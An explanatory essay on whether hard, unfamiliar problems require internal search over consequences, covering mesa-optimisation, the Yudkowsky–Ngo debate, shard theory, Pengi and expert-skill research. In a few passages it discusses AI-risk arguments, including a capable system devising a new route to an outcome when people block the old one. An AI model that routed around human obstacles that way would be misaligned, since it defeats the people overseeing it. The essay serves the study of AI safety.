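# Does solving hard, unfamiliar problems require internal search over consequences?

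## What the question asks

A solver, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, can approach a problem by applying what it learned earlier, or it can consider possible actions and choose one by working out where each would lead. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and neuroscience disagree about how hard and unfamiliar a problem a solver can handle with learning alone. Some think that past a certain point the solver must work out consequences. Others think that this point is a long way off, or that solvers mix the two so thoroughly that it makes little sense to look for a boundary.

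A party puzzle shows the difference on a small scale: cut a hole in a sheet of paper large enough for an adult to climb through. Most people's first idea is to cut out the middle and leave a thin frame. On an A4 sheet, that gives a hole a little under a metre round, which a slim person may just squeeze through but a broad-shouldered one will not. The method that works, described in *Climb through a hole in a sheet of paper* from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, is to fold the sheet in half and cut into it alternately from the folded side and the opposite side. The cuts are a centimetre apart, and each stops a centimetre short of the far edge. Slitting the fold everywhere except at the first and last loops then lets the sheet open into a single long band. The paper's area stays the same, but its edge is much longer. An A4 sheet covers about 624 square centimetres, so a band one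 centimetre wide made from all of it is roughly six metres long.

Somebody who did this at school can remember the cuts, while somebody who has never seen it has to imagine cuts and check what they would do to the paper. Both may end up standing inside the same loop, and an onlooker who saw only the finished cuts could not tell which of them had remembered. Psychologists face this problem in their experiments. *The Penny Drops*, an article on the study of insight, reports that solutions to the classic brainteasers are now so easy to find that experimenters commonly have to discard trials from people who already knew the puzzle.

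### Searching and remembering

Someone who does not know the trick might first think of cutting a spiral. She pictures the result, a long ribbon with two loose ends, and drops the idea because the ribbon has no hole in it. She imagines other patterns until one leaves a closed loop of the right size, and then she picks up the scissors. *Search over consequences* means this whole procedure of generating candidate actions or plans, predicting what each would lead to, and choosing one by evaluating those predictions. Yudkowsky's *Consequentialist cognition* describes much the same procedure, in which policies are selected by their predicted consequences. The requirements listed on Arbital, the reference site that carried his entry, include the ability to predict the outcomes of different actions and a way to rank those outcomes.

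Her predictions draw on a *world model*, which is information a solver can use to predict the effects of actions. Hers includes the facts that a cut removes no paper and that a strip attached at one end swings free. This information doesn't have to be stored separately or look like a picture. *Look-ahead* is a looser term that means representing possible future states or moves and letting them affect the present choice. A solver could look ahead along one line of play without comparing it with any other, which would fall short of a full search.

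The person who remembers the trick gives a *cached response*, an action or judgement that comes from earlier learning, without predicting outcomes when she chooses. She may have memorised the specific cuts, or she may have learned a general rule that closer cuts make a bigger loop, which also covers a smaller sheet or a larger climber. CSIRO advises anyone who gets stuck to halve the spacing to five millimetres, which by the arithmetic above would give about twelve metres of band. Much of the later argument depends on how general such stored rules can get.

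*Amortisation* means doing heavy computation during training so that a quick learned response can replace it later. This is worthwhile if the same sort of problem keeps coming back. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) observe that simple rules suffice for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a learned player doesn't need to search during the game.

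A *policy* is a mapping from situations, and sometimes goals, to actions. A solver who searches also has a policy. Given the same sheet and the same goal, she would make certain cuts, and we could write those cuts down as a mapping. The dispute is about how the solver computes the mapping. Psychologists and neuroscientists draw a similar line when they call a choice *model-based* if it rests on predicted outcomes and *model-free* if it rests on values or habits stored from past reward.

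Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about machines. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Whether a system fits that description depends on the algorithm it runs, and its behaviour alone isn't enough to tell. They give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle because a human designer optimised it to, but runs no algorithm itself. Their definition differs a little from search over consequences, because it requires an explicit objective and includes searches that involve no prediction of what the outputs would cause.

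### What makes a problem new

A *novel problem* is one the solver cannot solve by making small changes to solutions it has already learned. The paper puzzle is novel to one person and familiar to another, so novelty depends on the solver's history as much as on the problem. Novelty also comes in degrees. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, say they have no precise definition but offer a rough scale, from copying training data, through Go strategies nobody has seen before, to inventing special relativity from scratch.

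They define *hard* more exactly. A hard task has a vast space of possible action sequences, very few of which succeed. Those who set the task can specify only the outcome, because they do not know the steps, and the solver keeps meeting obstacles that are unfamiliar and unlike one another. They have in mind work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. The paper puzzle is far smaller, but there too the solver is given the result and has to work out the cuts.

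If a problem counts as novel only once stored knowledge has failed on it, then novel problems require something beyond stored knowledge by definition, and there is nothing left to investigate. To avoid this, an investigator has to judge novelty by comparing the problem with what the solver had already learned, before finding out how the solver solved it. This is difficult with people, because nobody has a full record of what a person has learned, and hardly easier with a system trained on a large part of the internet.

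A successful searcher considers only a handful of candidates, and something has to supply good ones. Trying everything is impossible even with an A4 sheet ruled into centimetre squares, 21 by 29, and cuts allowed only along the lines. That leaves 1,168 short segments, each either cut or uncut, which makes more than 10^350 patterns. Part of the difficulty may also lie in how the solver describes the problem. *Does Physical Interaction with Insight Problems Really Affect the Solution Rate?* separates problems that people solve as if exploring a labyrinth, backing out of dead ends, from insight problems, where they get stuck until they see the problem differently. Someone who takes "hole" to mean a piece removed from the middle can search diligently and still fail. Researchers disagree about whether the change of view is itself a kind of search, as they do about several other borderline cases.

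### Where the searching takes place

To say that a system solved a problem by search leaves open when the search happened and what carried it out.

The search may have happened during training. A learning algorithm searches through settings of a network's internal parameters, or weights, and keeps changes that improve performance. This is a search over possible networks, usually done before the problem at hand has come up, and the resulting network may not search at all. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of image classifiers, which training optimises heavily but which generally do not optimise anything themselves.

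The search may happen in a separate program that calls the network. The strongest chess, Go and shogi systems that Hubinger and colleagues could cite in 2019 worked this way. Programmers wrote a tree search, which explores branching sequences of moves, and the trained network supplied heuristics to guide it. The combined system searches, but we can't infer from this alone that the trained network does. More recent puzzle-solving systems often rely on *test-time search*, trying many candidate solutions after receiving the problem, or on *test-time training*, updating the model's weights at that stage. Test-time training blurs the line between learning and solving, since the weights change in response to the problem being solved.

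Search can also take place in writing. A language model that produces a *chain of thought*, the intermediate text before its answer, can write down a plan, spell out its consequences, find a fault and start again. Hubinger and colleagues argued that learned systems in general can carry out a complex search more easily if they can save and recall intermediate results, and written reasoning lets a language model do this.

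Finally, search could happen inside a single *forward pass*, one run of a neural network from input to output. It would have to fit within the network's fixed number of layers, and the network could not write anything down and come back to it. Search is hardest to detect here because nobody can read a network's internal activity the way they read text.

*Internal search* means search carried out by the problem-solver's own computation, not by a separate program that calls the problem-solver. Search in a language model's chain of thought counts, because the model generates every step, and so does search within a single forward pass. If programmers add a tree search that calls the network, that search is internal to the whole system but not to the network. Many apparent disagreements about whether "the AI" searches are resolved once people specify whether they mean the network or the whole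 system.

### Four claims of different strength

The statement that hard new problems require search can mean at least four things, and writers slide between them.

1. Logical necessity: nothing could possibly solve such problems without search.
2. Practical necessity: nothing of feasible size could, given realistic limits on memory and computation.
3. Tendency: training systems to solve such problems will tend to produce search, whether or not some other solution exists.
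4. Usefulness: search helps, but a solver can do without it.

A single counterexample, even one that nobody could build, refutes the claim that search is logically necessary. A table listing a correct action for every situation in some finite range of problems would solve all of them by lookup. Some problems also have a direct method. To find the number that gives twelve when tripled, one divides twelve by three, without considering any candidates. Evidence from brains or trained networks has no bearing on this claim, which only argument can settle. The claim covers every conceivable solver and looks false, but few of the interesting disputes depend on it.

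Most defenders of search need to show that it is practically necessary. Barnett and Gillen argue that a system cannot have memorised a strategy for every obstacle, because there could be arbitrarily many, and that computing all the strategies in advance would take far more computation than working out each one as its obstacle appears. The relevant evidence includes counting arguments and theorems about how small a policy can be while still covering a given range of problems. Observing a single system of ordinary size that solved hard, truly novel problems and demonstrably did not search would refute the claim. Finding a system that does search would not establish it, since the system might have been able to solve the problems another way.

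The tendency claim concerns what training actually finds. Hubinger and colleagues give a small mathematical model of the pressure towards search. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of candidates still in play, and suppose the environment contains N kinds of situation that each demand a completely different policy. Let x be the amount of search the trained system does for itself when it runs, and f(x) the share of P that training must spend to build a system capable of it. Whatever is left over goes into tuning ready-made responses and has to stretch across all N situations, whereas the system can direct its own search entirely at the situation in front of it. Training then favours the x that maximises

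(P − f(x)) / N + x.

So one more bit of run-time search is worth having as long as it takes fewer than N bits away from training. That condition is hard to meet when N, the number of kinds of situation, is ten, and easy when it is a million. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and concede that many of its assumptions are questionable. The assumption most open to challenge is that each situation needs its own distinct policy, because if one learned rule serves thousands of situations, the effective N shrinks and most of the pressure towards search disappears. They also list factors that work against search. A penalty on running time favours responses worked out in advance, and training that improves a network by small steps may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place. Such arguments can make the tendency more or less plausible, but the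 direct evidence comes from examining the internals of trained networks. The strongest test of this kind is a *causal intervention*, in which an experimenter changes a network's internal activity to see whether its output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

The obvious way to test the claim that search is useful but dispensable is to remove search and measure how much skill remains on each kind of problem. One can switch off the tree search around a game-playing network, or give a chess master seconds instead of minutes. If performance holds up on familiar positions but collapses on unfamiliar ones, the result supports the practical necessity of search much more strongly than an average over both would suggest. Neither change guarantees that all search has stopped, however, because the network or the player may still search internally.

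AI safety researchers care about this question because the answer affects how they expect capable machines to behave. A system that amounts to a bundle of reflexes may fail in odd ways, but it will not devise a new route to an outcome when somebody blocks the old one. If competence on hard problems brings planning with it, nobody can assume that a highly capable system is such a bundle. Barnett and Gillen, who wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, base their case for catastrophe partly on the claim that an AI able to do difficult new science will behave as though it selects actions for their outcomes. A commenter on *ricraz's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, recalls the common expectation that AI would begin as a bag of heuristics and end as a rational agent, and complains that the stage in between remains obscure. The worry applies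 even if planning is only a practical necessity rather than a logical one, or just a strong tendency in the way developers actually train their systems. It is a separate question whether a system that represents consequences is also motivated by them. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches has enough structure for us to expect a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that this assumption still needs examining.

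## The case that hard new problems require search

The argument for search can start from the problem alone, with no assumptions about brains or neural networks.

1. A hard problem has an enormous number of candidate solutions, and very few of them work.
2. If the problem is also novel, nothing the solver has stored points to one of those few.
3. Luck won't find one either, so something has to tell good candidates from bad.
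4. A candidate is good because of what it would lead to. With no stored response to go by, the solver's only guide is a prediction of what each candidate would lead to.
5. The solver must therefore generate candidates, predict their outcomes and choose by those predictions, which is search over consequences.

People who hold this view usually defend one part of it, in looser terms, and some of them stop short of "must".

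The idea is almost as old as AI research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first problem-solving programs, proposed a "heuristic search hypothesis" in a 1976 paper. They argued that intelligent systems solve problems by generating possible solutions and modifying them until one works. They called the search heuristic because the solver needs information about which candidates to try, since it would never finish if it tried them all.

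### Few plans work

Simon had earlier used a safe to show how much such information can shorten a search. A lock with ten dials and a hundred settings on each has 10^20 combinations, so a burglar who tries them blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about five hundred. The correct combination is equally rare in both cases, so rarity alone does not make a problem hard. The solver must also be unable to tell when it is getting closer.

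The burglar with the faulty lock doesn't predict anything either; he just turns a dial and listens. When trials take little time or effort and mistakes are harmless, real outcomes can guide a solver as well as imagined ones, so the case for prediction is strongest when trials are slow, laborious or irreversible. The philosopher Daniel Dennett ranked minds partly by this difference. His "Skinnerian creatures" try actions out and repeat the ones that work, while his "Popperian creatures" test actions in an internal model first, so they can reject a fatal action before taking it.

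A written exchange between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2021 did much to shape the present debate. Ngo is an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Gillen also worked. Yudkowsky described the problems he had in mind as searches for an action or plan x that makes V(f(x)) high, where f maps x to its result and V scores that result. He said repeatedly that he found this hard to explain.

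Raemon's LessWrong post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is a fictionalised paraphrase of a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The Wentworth character imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work, with nobody choosing or acting. He says that the space of plans is exponentially large and most plans fail, though people tend to suppose that if they asked an AI for a hundred plans, perhaps half would be reasonable. He thinks the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search", and that people mistakenly locate it in the AI that makes decisions.

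This extends the argument to a system that never acts and only writes plans for others, because somebody still has to pick a working plan from the list. It does not specify how that plan is picked. A plan could also be ranked first because of centuries of other people's trial and error.

A reply on the same page, evidently by Ngo, replaces curing cancer in Raemon's argument with beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. Ngo observes that the argument has the same structure in every case, yet nobody thinks a chess program must be a dangerous agent. He argues that machines beat humans so easily at chess because humans are poorly built for abstract thinking, and that machines with little agency might beat them at cancer research too. Ngo was disputing the need for agency, and another commenter pointed out that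 chess programs do search through moves and evaluate the results. But Ngo's objection also applies to search, because Raemon's argument includes no measure of difficulty and so can't be used to determine which problems learned responses can't solve. Learned responses are enough for tic-tac-toe, but the argument alone doesn't establish whether they are enough for curing cancer.

### Rulebooks and obstacles

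Yudkowsky doubts that a solver could store everything it needs, because f, the function from actions to results, is complicated. Achieving even a simple goal in the real world can require very complicated behaviour. He compared an official who follows a book of regulations with a person who looks at the situation and works out what to do. To be as effective as that person, the official would need a book with a rule for every detail of reality that an observer could detect, and that book would be too big to manage. Ngo accepted this.

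The size of the book depends on how many situations each rule covers, and one of Yudkowsky's own examples suggests that a rule can cover many. A system that learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, even if no blue car appeared in training, because the skill is nearly the same. Yudkowsky used this example to argue that related abilities come together and that developers cannot easily get one without the others. It is also an example of a learned response that works in a case the system never met in training.

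Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing deep patterns from shallow ones. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had memorised a great many shallow patterns. He and Ngo roughly agreed that a system's patterns are shallow if it fails on examples slightly outside its data. Yudkowsky began to predict that a successor might learn to multiply 27 by 18 but not to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He broke off to concede that the two tasks were more closely related than this implied, given the evidence from Codex, a model for writing computer code.

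Yudkowsky was asked why training would produce general solvers. He replied that difficult problems break into many subproblems, and that one set of patterns that works across all of them is easier for training to find than a separate solution for each. This is a good reason to expect generality but a weaker reason to expect search, since a pattern that covers many subproblems could be a very good general rule rather than a search procedure.

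His remarks on mathematics and science bear more directly on search. He thought it possible that a "shallow mind" could prove something like the ABC conjecture, a famous claim in number theory, by practising against itself and memorising patterns of proof. But he expected such a mind to need an outer program to direct its search, like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. So he expected the whole system to search even in the case most favourable to memorised patterns. Science requires more, because a scientist has to think up experiments, and a good experiment is one that would turn out differently under different hypotheses. It is hard to see how anyone could judge a new experiment without considering its possible results.

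Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, later made a related argument about long tasks in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He considers tasks such as large, novel engineering projects, where obstacles keep disrupting the plan. A solver that switched to a new target at each obstacle would not reach any particular goal. To succeed, it has to notice what has gone wrong, understand it, find a way around it and return to the original target. On this account, a long project poses many small novel problems in a row, and a solver that can only handle familiar ones will eventually get stuck.

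Soares calls this reorienting behaviour "wanting" in a behaviourist sense and expressly makes no claim about what goes on inside, so his argument gives only limited support to the case for search. A thermostat can return a room to twenty degrees after someone opens a window without predicting anything. It fails when the boiler breaks because it has only one correction for one kind of disturbance. To conclude that hard problems require search, we have to add that the obstacles differ from one another and that no manageable set of fixed corrections covers them. Soares says the connection between succeeding at hard tasks and reorienting feels almost tautological, and a reviewer on the same page complains that it is obvious and not crisply argued. If a hard task is defined as reaching an outcome despite obstacles, anyone who succeeds must get past obstacles, but how they do so is disputed.

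### Why training might produce a searcher

Hubinger and colleagues argue that guaranteeing a given level of performance requires narrowing down the space of possible policies by some minimum number of bits, just as picking out the one right combination of Simon's safe takes about 66 bits. Either training or the trained system can do this narrowing.

The toy model from Hubinger and colleagues, in which diverse environments favour optimisation at run time, rests on a more general claim that search generalises further than heuristics do. Heuristics have to work in every situation that arises, and training can correct them only after they fail, whereas a system that searches can adjust to a new situation immediately. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with plants and animals. Plants follow policies tuned directly by evolution, which have to be simple because that tuning is spread over so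 many possible circumstances. Animals with nervous systems can do some of the optimisation themselves, using what they currently perceive. The paper also suggests that an ordinary learned network that played chess well would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally, given reasonable limits on computation.

The weak point in this argument is that a searcher also depends on stored knowledge. Its predictions come from a world model, and if the model is wrong about the new situation, the searcher will choose a plan that works only in the model. So we need a reason to think a stored model remains more useful in new situations than a stored policy. The best reason is that one fact about the world can be used for many purposes. Someone facing the paper puzzle can use the fact that cutting removes no paper to assess any pattern of cuts, for any goal, while a memorised sequence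 of cuts serves one goal. This is persuasive when the problem is new but its parts behave in familiar ways. If the parts behave in unfamiliar ways, the searcher has to experiment first and has no obvious advantage.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training may produce search because training methods tend to favour simpler learned algorithms, and a very short search procedure can replace a long list of instructions. Take a system that must output a path through one particular maze. If the route passes five hundred left-or-right junctions, recording it takes five hundred bits, and a route twenty times as long takes ten thousand. A procedure for finding paths stays the same length however large the maze. If training favours short algorithms strongly enough, it might therefore produce a system that can solve every maze, even though it was trained on only one.

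However, compression favours any short procedure that works, whether or not it is a search. One can solve a maze without loops by shading in every dead end on the map, then every dead end this creates, until only the route is left. This method is short and general, but it doesn't involve proposing a path and checking where it leads. For most hard problems other than mazes, we don't know whether a similar shortcut exists. The argument also applies only to tasks with some common structure to exploit. Hubinger and colleagues note that a classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing from compression.

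They also doubt how strongly the pressure applies to current methods. Evolution has to fit the design of a brain into DNA, which favours compact designs, whereas deep learning sets a network's weights directly, without that constraint. A program with a short description can also take a long time to run. They conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem would never contain an optimiser. Like such a circuit, a forward pass has a fixed number of steps, so training a network to answer in one pass may favour stored responses. In *dxu's shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, dxu writes that heuristics generally do worse than search as the environment gets more complex, unless the search takes too much computation, and that a mixture does best in practice.

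### Past consequences and predicted ones

The weakest step in the argument is the one from "a candidate is good because of what it would lead to" to "the solver must predict what it would lead to". Yudkowsky himself gave a clear example of the gap when Ngo asked where in a cat the search for mouse-catching movements takes place. When a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments occur all over its brain. Later the brain looks up the adjusted patterns, with no obvious search at that moment. The lookups all help to catch the mouse because earlier catches and misses shaped them.

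In this account, the cat's behaviour depends on the consequences of earlier pounces, and the cat doesn't need to predict how the next one will end. If a solver can use learned responses to pick good actions because similar actions worked before, it doesn't have to rely on prediction, and step 4 needs further support.

Yudkowsky would not count this as a refutation, partly because he uses "consequentialist" and "search" more broadly. He called the whole cat "a baby consequentialist" and described planning as just one way to succeed at search. He applies these terms according to what a system does, not how it does it. He asked Ngo to imagine a time machine that emits whatever actions will lead to more paperclips. It would steer events as effectively as any planner, without thinking. Soares, summarising the debate, wrote that the consequentialism is in the plan and not in the cognition. Focusing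 on the plan may well be right when asking what a powerful plan would do to the world. But search as defined here requires generating options and predicting their consequences at the moment of choice, so neither the time machine nor a cat running on lookups is searching. Someone could therefore accept that hard problems require consequentialism in Yudkowsky's broad sense without accepting that the solver looks ahead.

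The best defence of the claim that hard new problems require search is based on novelty. Past outcomes can shape responses only to situations that resemble past ones in relevant ways. A cat that relies on looking up what worked before has nothing to draw on when new prey is unlike anything it has caught. Yudkowsky pointed out that no animal evolved to find iron ore and smelt itself claws, though such claws would be useful. He said that people have spaceships and cats do not partly because people search more explicitly. Soares added, as Barnett and Gillen also argue, that a solver that replans as it goes saves effort because it can ignore contingencies that never arise.

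Learning from real outcomes also requires waiting for them, and a solver facing a problem for the first time may not be able to wait. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* illustrates the alternative with a 1970 experiment on chimpanzees. The experimenter locks food in a transparent box, puts the key to that box in another transparent box, and so on through five boxes. A second chain of five boxes leads to no food. The chimpanzee chooses between the two keys that start the chains, and chimpanzees can learn to choose correctly. If the experimenter rearranges the boxes each time, remembering which key worked before doesn't help, and the animal has to trace the chain from key to food or from food to key. It could still have learned tracing as a general skill, but defenders of search can accept that, since a learned skill of working out where choices lead is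 what they mean by internal search.

Proponents of this argument differ in how much they claim. Simon Skade makes a strong claim in his LessWrong post on what he calls the "thinking loop", *Goal-Directed Reasoning and Why It Matters* (30 December 2025), which he summarises by writing that "To solve novel problems, a mind must search for plans". Yudkowsky claimed less. When Ngo paraphrased him as holding that an AI able to do such difficult tasks would *need* to search in a general way, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary across all possible designs. His claim was about what developers are likely to get by default. He also described how that claim could turn out to be wrong. Training might accumulate "zillions of shallow patterns" that overlap and recombine until the whole system could design working nanomachines. He counted this among the more plausible miracles, but did not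 expect it.

Ngo thought that Yudkowsky was relying too heavily on one very abstract idea. Yudkowsky answered that failing to grasp an abstraction might feel like that from the inside, which could be true but gives a doubter nothing to check. Soares admitted that he had already been surprised once, with GPT, by how far shallow memorised patterns could reach, and that he might be surprised again, but he still predicted they would not be enough. The defence of step 4 depends on that prediction, because if learned patterns recombine widely enough, a solver can handle a problem that is new to it by lookup, without predicting anything.

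## The case that learned responses are enough

The idea that simple responses can combine into behaviour that looks planned is much older than language models. In *Pengi* (1987), Philip Agre and David Chapman described a program of that name that played the arcade game Pengo. As Spector explains in *Situated Activity*, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and can kill a bee by kicking a block into it. Agre and Chapman called the program's play "apparently planful activity" and said that it needed no explicit model of the world.

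At each moment Pengi looks for arrangements on the screen that call for an action. If a block next to the penguin lines up with a bee and nothing stands between them, Pengi kicks the block. If the block is only nearby, Pengi moves the penguin towards it, since the bee may still be in line when the penguin arrives. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) write that Pengi "constructs no plans and does no simulation". In a footnote, they also object to a colleague who took them to believe in action without any anticipation of the future. The arrangements Pengi looks for predict what will happen next. Agre and Chapman knew how kicked blocks behave and chose the rules accordingly, so Pengi doesn't have to work it out during the game. This is like amortisation, except that programmers did the hard work instead of a training process.

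Pengi is therefore good evidence of what rules can do once somebody has found them, but not that learning would find them. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) thought the best criticisms of the program were that it worked in only one domain, didn't improve with practice and couldn't recognise some kinds of novel situation. He hoped that an ability to learn from practice might fix all three. But he also wrote that Pengi's design was good at getting about in the world and "not good at solving problems", and that many tasks require people to make and use plans.

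### Robots and experts

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, went further in his 1991 essay "Intelligence without Representation". Earlier robots typically built a model of the room, planned a route through it and then moved. Brooks built robots out of layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robot used its sensors to locate an object each time, instead of storing the object's position. Herbert, a robot from his lab, collected drink cans from people's desks. Its arm began to reach when its wheels stopped turning, and its fingers closed when something came between them, so no part of Herbert needed a plan for fetching a can.

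Brooks expected reasoning to be fairly simple to add once a machine could perceive and move well, because evolution took far longer to produce perception and movement than reasoning. But the time reasoning took to evolve is weak evidence about whether it involves search, and fetching cans is a much simpler problem than curing cancer.

In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, proposed that learners begin with explicit rules and gradually leave them behind. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates this with driving. A novice changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number. A competent driver leaving a motorway considers the speed and the road surface, decides he is going too fast, and then chooses between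 easing off and braking. An expert lifts his foot off the accelerator and brakes by the right amount without deliberating. On this account, experts have learned to perceive differences between situations that once looked alike, and they have a response for each class of situation. A strong chess player may distinguish about 100,000 types of position. Gary Klein's studies of fireground commanders also describe experts who act without comparing options.

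The brothers tested the idea on Julio Kaplan, an international master at chess. He played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out at about one a second, and he more than held his own over a series of games. The addition presumably left little room for deliberate calculation, though it may not have stopped every brief look-ahead. The brothers also did not compare his play in familiar and unfamiliar positions.

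The Dreyfuses limit their claim to familiar situations. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, restate it as "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions", but only when things are proceeding normally. Stuart Dreyfus accepts that the traditional picture, in which people calculate with rules and facts, correctly describes "the expert facing an unfamiliar situation". So the Dreyfus account attributes a very wide range of expert behavior to learned responses, but not the solving of hard, unfamiliar problems.

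### Many rules at once

Anyone who thinks learned responses can also handle novel problems has to explain how. The modern explanation begins with a neural network that has learned many rules, each triggered by some feature of the context. Several rules can be active at once, and each makes some outputs more likely and others less likely.

A network with one rule for each of twenty features, each either present or absent, can respond to all 1,048,576 possible situations, including those that never came up in training. The responses will be good if the features matter more or less independently. If one feature can reverse the significance of another, the network needs extra rules for some of the 190 pairs, and perhaps for some of the 1,140 triples. The more the features interact, the closer the number of rules needed gets to the number of situations.

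Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, describes how such rules might form. The Alignment Forum's overview, *Shard Theory*, defines a shard as a computation in a biological or artificial network that becomes active in certain contexts and steers behaviour. If a shard leads to reward, training strengthens the circuits behind it, making it more likely to activate in similar contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The brain strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke, and these become a lasting influence on later choices.

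Shard theory is mainly about values. The introduction to AXRP's 2023 podcast interview with Pope raised the question of whether superhuman AI would be a ruthless, coherent optimiser or a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". The same picture suggests that competence could also be a patchwork, with different learned pieces taking over in different contexts, but not that all the pieces are reflexes. In Pope and Turner's example, retold in *Shard theory: is it true for humans?*, a baby who likes juice learns to grab the pouch, to move around looking for it, and to model where it might be. Modelling is a learned response here, but it is also a large part of what defenders of search mean by search.

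### Three ways to handle something new

*Composition* means putting known parts together. A child who has learned column addition can add 4,827 and 3,596 without ever having seen that sum. Seven and six make thirteen, so she writes 3 and carries 1. Two, nine and the carried 1 make twelve, so she writes 2 and carries 1. She does the same with the remaining columns and gets 8,423. With a hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, she can add any of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and she never has to guess a total and check it.

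She hasn't seen this sum before, but she knows the procedure, so she knows which part to use next. Many hard problems lack such a procedure. Ten familiar steps can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and a solver that doesn't know the right one needs either a very good learned sense of what comes next or a way to test some orders mentally. A learned sense of this kind can partly meet that need. Agre and Chapman report that Pengi interleaved its routines and combined them in useful ways that they had not anticipated.

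*Abstraction* means ignoring differences that don't matter. An ordinary program might label two bees BEE-34 and BEE-35, while Pengi recognises "the-bee-I-am-chasing", whichever bee that is at the time. In a game with twenty bees and fifty blocks, separate rules for kicking each block at each bee would come to a thousand, and a new bee would require fifty more. The single rule "kick the block beside me at the bee I am chasing" covers every case, including the new bee. Chapman's block-stacking program keeps its rules few in a similar way, by treating whatever sits on top of the block it needs as junk.

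The rule fails if an ignored difference matters. If the new bee could survive a blow from a block, Pengi would keep kicking blocks at it. Hubert Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, described a general form of this difficulty. Any two things have countless similarities and differences, so past examples alone don't determine which new cases a learner should treat as the same. He thought people generalise alike because they share a brain structure, meet things in a similar order thanks to their similar bodies, and find the same outcomes satisfying. He concluded that a network without a body would almost certainly fail to learn the similarities people see. He was too pessimistic about networks, because language models have no bodies and still learn many of those similarities from text. The difficulty remains for problems where people don't yet know which similarities matter.

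*Stepwise action* means choosing one step, letting the world produce the result, and then choosing again. Agre and Chapman describe a position in which no block lines up with the bee. The penguin can kick one block to the right so that it hits a second block and stops in line with the bee, then walk round to the top of the first block and kick it down at the bee. A planning program would write out four steps (walk, kick, walk, kick) and keep checking that no other bee had spoiled the plan. Pengi recognises the arrangement, goes to the first block and kicks it. Once the game has moved the block into line, Pengi responds as it would to any nearby block that lines up with a bee. It doesn't need to represent the last kick as part of a longer sequence.

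Acting step by step explains the second kick much better than the first. Kicking a block that isn't lined up with any bee makes sense only because of what it leads to, and Pengi does it because its programmers supplied a rule for that arrangement. A position that called for two preparatory kicks would probably need another rule. Agre and Chapman admit that Pengi regularly does silly things in situations they had not wired it for. A solver that acts step by step can often observe results instead of predicting them, but it still needs some reason to take a first step that looks pointless.

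People also rely on their surroundings for details they haven't worked out in advance. Agre and Chapman gave three people who didn't know the area one sentence of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station three blocks away. The sentence named a street that had no sign nearby and left out a detour round a fence, but all three found the station. Their success shows that a plan can be much simpler than the activity it guides, though they may still have pictured a way round the fence before taking it. Agre and Horswill (1997) add in *Lifeworld Analysis* that agents maintain conventions and regularities in their surroundings that reduce how much they need to compute. A person working on an unfamiliar problem may have few such conventions to rely on.

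### Long tasks

In a comment on Soares's argument that long tasks need a solver that keeps returning to its target, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered that language models already adapt to obstacles in a limited way. When asked how to achieve something, a model will suggest methods, and if those are blocked, it will suggest others. He saw no compelling argument that long tasks were special. Soares had given the example of writing a series of books with lots of foreshadowing. Christiano pointed out that a writer could decide what will happen, note it down, and then write the earlier chapters with hints of it. Each step is fairly short, and the writer doesn't have to predict the ending again in every chapter.

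Christiano mostly disputed whether such a system would *want* the outcome. He was willing to assume that it would be good at working out which actions lead to which consequences, and a system that chooses actions this way is searching. His reply therefore doesn't support the idea that long tasks can be done without search.

Turner replied that he expected AIs to manage tasks such as writing books with foreshadowing without general goal-directedness that carried over between situations. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI-written novels would win at least half of blind comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookshop. If that happened, he was 85% confident that AIs "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. He admitted that he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept, and another commenter thought the disagreement was almost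 entirely about this definition.

Turner also expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolding, meaning outside programs that repeatedly prompt a model to plan, criticise the plan, carry it out and review the result. The model could perhaps do its part with learned responses, but the whole system would propose plans and judge them before acting, so even if Turner's prediction clearly succeeded, that would not show that long tasks can be done without search.

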